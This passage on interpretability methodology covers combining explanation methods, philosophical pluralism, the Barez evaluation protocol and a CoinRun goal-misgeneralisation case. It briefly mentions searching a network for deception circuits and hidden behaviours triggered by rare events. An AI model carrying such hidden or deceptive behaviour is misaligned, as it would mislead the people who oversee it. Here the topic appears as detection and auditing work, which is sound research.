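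Adding methods increases coverage only if they examine different parts of the network. Three methods applied to one layer leave the other layers unexamined. Two methods that each cover 30% of the computations together cover between 30% and 60%, or 51% if the overlap is random. Nobody knows how to measure such percentages for a whole network. Investigators can measure how much of a particular behaviour a circuit accounts for, and Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60–80%. When a search for a deception circuit finds nothing, they recommend stating what the search covered, such as the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, and claiming only that no deception circuit was found there.

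An explanation can also be careful, well supported and still incomplete. The standard example concerns small networks that learned group operations. These operations combine two elements into a third, as when two successive shuffles of a deck of cards have the same effect as a single different shuffle. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks using representation theory, which describes the elements as matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues explained them using cosets, which divide a group into subsets of equal size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that both explanations of the same model appear valid, but their mechanisms contradict each other. Wu and colleagues later showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that includes them. Averaging the two explanations or choosing one of them would not have produced this account.

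### Can rival explanations both be right?

Many philosophers of science would not expect every such case to have a single best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) contrasts monists, who hold that science ultimately aims for one complete account of the world, with pluralists, who hold that models are partial and depend on people's interests, as maps do. A road map and a geological map of the same region show different things, and both can be accurate. Kellert, Longino and Waters (2006) go further in *Scientific pluralism*, arguing that some phenomena require several accounts, which may be incompatible, because the world is complex and any representation of it is limited.

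Schuster and Boge take a "strongly pluralist stance" on explanations of AI systems. One can explain a rainbow by the laws of optics or by following sunlight through raindrops, and the better choice depends on what the listener wants to know. Similarly, a researcher looking for a fault in a network needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. But if several methods share a goal and are each reliable on their own, yet give incompatible results, they conclude that we can't trust any of the explanations.

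In *Why integrative pluralism?*, the philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell discusses models of how social insects divide up work. One model may cover only the effects of genetic differences between workers, and another only the effects of learning. These models don't contradict each other, because each describes what would happen if nothing else interfered. But they can conflict when a biologist applies them to a particular case, where the causes act together. Honeybee colonies are genetically diverse and most ant colonies are not, so a model that helps to explain the bees may be irrelevant to the ants. Mitchell concludes that no single theory of divided labour will cover both, but that honeybees and leaf-cutting ants each have only one true integrated explanation.

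Mitchell rejects the idea that any account is as good as any other. She also rejects the idea that researchers who ask different kinds of question can ignore one another, because a cause one group studies may affect the process another is trying to explain. *Integration without Unification* (Mitchell and Dietrich, 2006) argues that biologists can integrate explanations of complex phenomena without unifying biology as a whole.

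There is no general recipe for combining partial explanations. Physicists can add the forces on an object, but Mitchell points out that the effects of many biological causes can't simply be added. The cells of a slime mould live separately while food is plentiful, but when it runs out, tens of thousands of them gather into a body with a stalk that releases spores, which is not the sum of what the cells do alone. Adding up separate findings about the parts of a neural network may likewise fail to explain the whole if the network has strong interactions or backup pathways. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) argue that integration is neither desirable nor achievable in some cases in contemporary biology.

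### The case for one coordinated account

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that no single method suits every purpose, but think research on explaining AI has become too fragmented. Most of it matches individual methods to individual situations, an approach they call "divide and conquer". They argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test every input it may meet. Separate results don't provide this knowledge, just as recording the brain's electrical activity doesn't reveal its anatomy. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying parts, working out what each part does and testing how they work together.

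One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An attribution map could highlight the label without explaining why it outweighs the apple. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This let them predict how written labels would mislead the model.

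Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their inputs back through five layers, a circuit with about 50,000 weights. They used artificial images to test whether the neurons instead detected a few particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original circuit did.

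This shows how much a coordinated study can achieve, but only for one function in the early layers of one image classifier. Kästner and Crook call it a proof of principle. They accept that such work takes so much time and skill that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also see the two approaches as complementary, since researchers can use individual methods as tools within a coordinated study.

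The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Pluralism is a good policy for choosing questions and methods, because a developer, a user and a regulator need different things. But a particular agent is the kind of concrete case that Mitchell describes. It performs one computation on a given input, and contradictory accounts of that computation can't both be true. The Sokoban studies show what a coordinated account of such a computation can look like, but the web-agent study shows that researchers can't always produce one.

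### When is a conflict harmless?

According to *Explanation in biology*, whether two explanations compete or complement each other depends on the researchers' aims. But aims can be vague, and people can claim different aims to avoid a test their explanation might fail. A more practical check is whether the two explanations predict different results for any experiment on the same agent.

If they never do, the conflict is harmless for anyone who wants to predict or change the agent's behaviour. This is true of marginal and conditional Shapley scores, and of a coarse description and a detailed one that implies it.

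If the predictions differ, at least one explanation is wrong. How much this matters depends on where they differ. "It pursues the coin" and "it runs right" make the same predictions on the original CoinRun levels, so someone who will run the agent only on those levels can ignore the difference. Anyone who plans to use the agent elsewhere needs to find out which explanation is right.

Sometimes two explanations make different predictions about a situation that investigators can't create, such as a rare event that would trigger a hidden behaviour. Investigators should then report both explanations and, if the agent will act before the conflict is resolved, prepare for the more dangerous one to be true.

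### A procedure for combining methods

These points suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down the target question, including the agent, the situations and the output or behaviour to explain.
2. List the assumptions behind each method and the data it uses, and mark those that several methods share.
3. Test each method alone, on cases where the answer is known and on networks that lack the supposed mechanism.
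4. List the explanations that are still possible and derive a prediction on which they differ.
5. Run that experiment on the original agent.
6. Report every result, including failed tests, and state what remains unexplained.

The first step keeps investigators from joining or averaging answers to different questions. The second exposes findings that restate one another in different terms. Writing down the prediction before the experiment makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards, and testing the original agent is a direct check on the conclusion of a long chain of inferences.

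Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to value a new prediction above a good fit to old data. They distinguish accuracy, the probability that an explanation gives to the data its authors already had, from fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data they had not seen. They also warn against rescuing an explanation by adding exceptions. An explanation $E$ is "hard to vary" if no small change to it raises

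$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Adding an exception is justified only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. The choice of complexity measure can affect the ranking, so this is a guide and not a mechanical test.

For assessing a single method, Barez and colleagues propose a protocol with five steps. Researchers define the model, layers and behaviour under study and say what would count as success. They choose baselines, such as random directions in the activations, and apply the method with different random seeds and settings. Then they evaluate the results on five dimensions and report all five, including the failures. The last column applies each dimension to a supposed coin feature:

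| Dimension | Question | Check on a coin feature |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Compare the feature's score with the change in the agent's moves when researchers alter it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Measure the share of levels on which altering the feature makes a difference |
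| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with other seeds and settings |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove the feature, then everything else, and check whether unrelated skills such as jumping are affected |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Ask people to predict the agent's path with and without it |

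The protocol fits mainly into the first, third and sixth steps of the procedure above. It makes each finding more trustworthy but does not require researchers to test two surviving explanations against each other. A method could do well on all five dimensions while a rival explanation did equally well. The fourth and fifth steps are meant to distinguish between them.

Barez and colleagues admit that their measures are not the only reasonable ones and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. The buzzsaw experiment by Hilton and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Disabling one feature raised deaths by buzzsaw from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of performance lost. If performance means avoiding death by buzzsaw, it fell from 99.63% to 87.24%, so the necessity score is

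$$1 - \frac{87.24}{99.63} \approx 0.12$$

But when the buzzsaws were invisible, deaths rose only to 32.20%, since the agent often survives without seeing them. Comparing the two increases gives

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 0.39$$

The feature looks minor by the first measure but important by the second. The second measure is more informative about how the agent detects buzzsaws because it excludes levels where detection makes no difference. Researchers should therefore publish the raw figures as well as the score.

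Evaluating all five dimensions also takes a lot of resources, and the studies with human participants are slow and partly subjective. A method that does well on one task may do badly on another. For a small investigation, it makes sense to start with the dimension that could most easily overturn the conclusion.

### Applying the procedure to the coin agent

For the original CoinRun agent, a suitable target question is "When the coin is not at the right-hand end of the level, what determines where the policy goes?" Findings about the critic don't help answer this unless someone shows that they also apply to the policy. If the investigator starts with a record of successful runs, a decision tree and an attribution map, the list of assumptions will show that all three depend on the original levels.

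Testing each method alone requires agents whose goals are better known, such as one trained with coins in random places and one rewarded for touching the wall. If a method gives the same explanation for both, it can't help to answer the target question. For the original agent, three explanations remain, and they predict different results when the levels change:

| Explanation | Coin away from the end | Permeable end wall | Wall on the left, no coin |
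|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues the coin | Goes to the coin | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| It heads for the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes left |
| It moves right | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall | Goes right |

Langosco and colleagues ran the first two experiments, and the results matched only the third explanation. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through every time. If it had an independent 3% chance of stopping each time, the chance of this result would be only about 3%. The policy therefore seems to move right rather than head for the wall.

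Someone could still defend the coin explanation by adding that the agent pursues the coin only when the coin is at the right-hand end. This fits the results, but "it moves right" fits them about as well without the exception. The wall explanation has a better defence, since an agent that heads for a wall might not stop when it gets there. The third experiment in the table would test this, because its result depends on which way the agent goes, not on what the agent does on arrival. The unfamiliar layout might confuse the agent, so the investigator should first check that agents trained to touch walls on either side go left.

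The last step is to report what these experiments leave open. The coin may still influence the agent's path, so "it moves right" may not be the whole explanation. Neither experiment identifies the computation that makes the agent move right, or any part of that computation that the coin affects.
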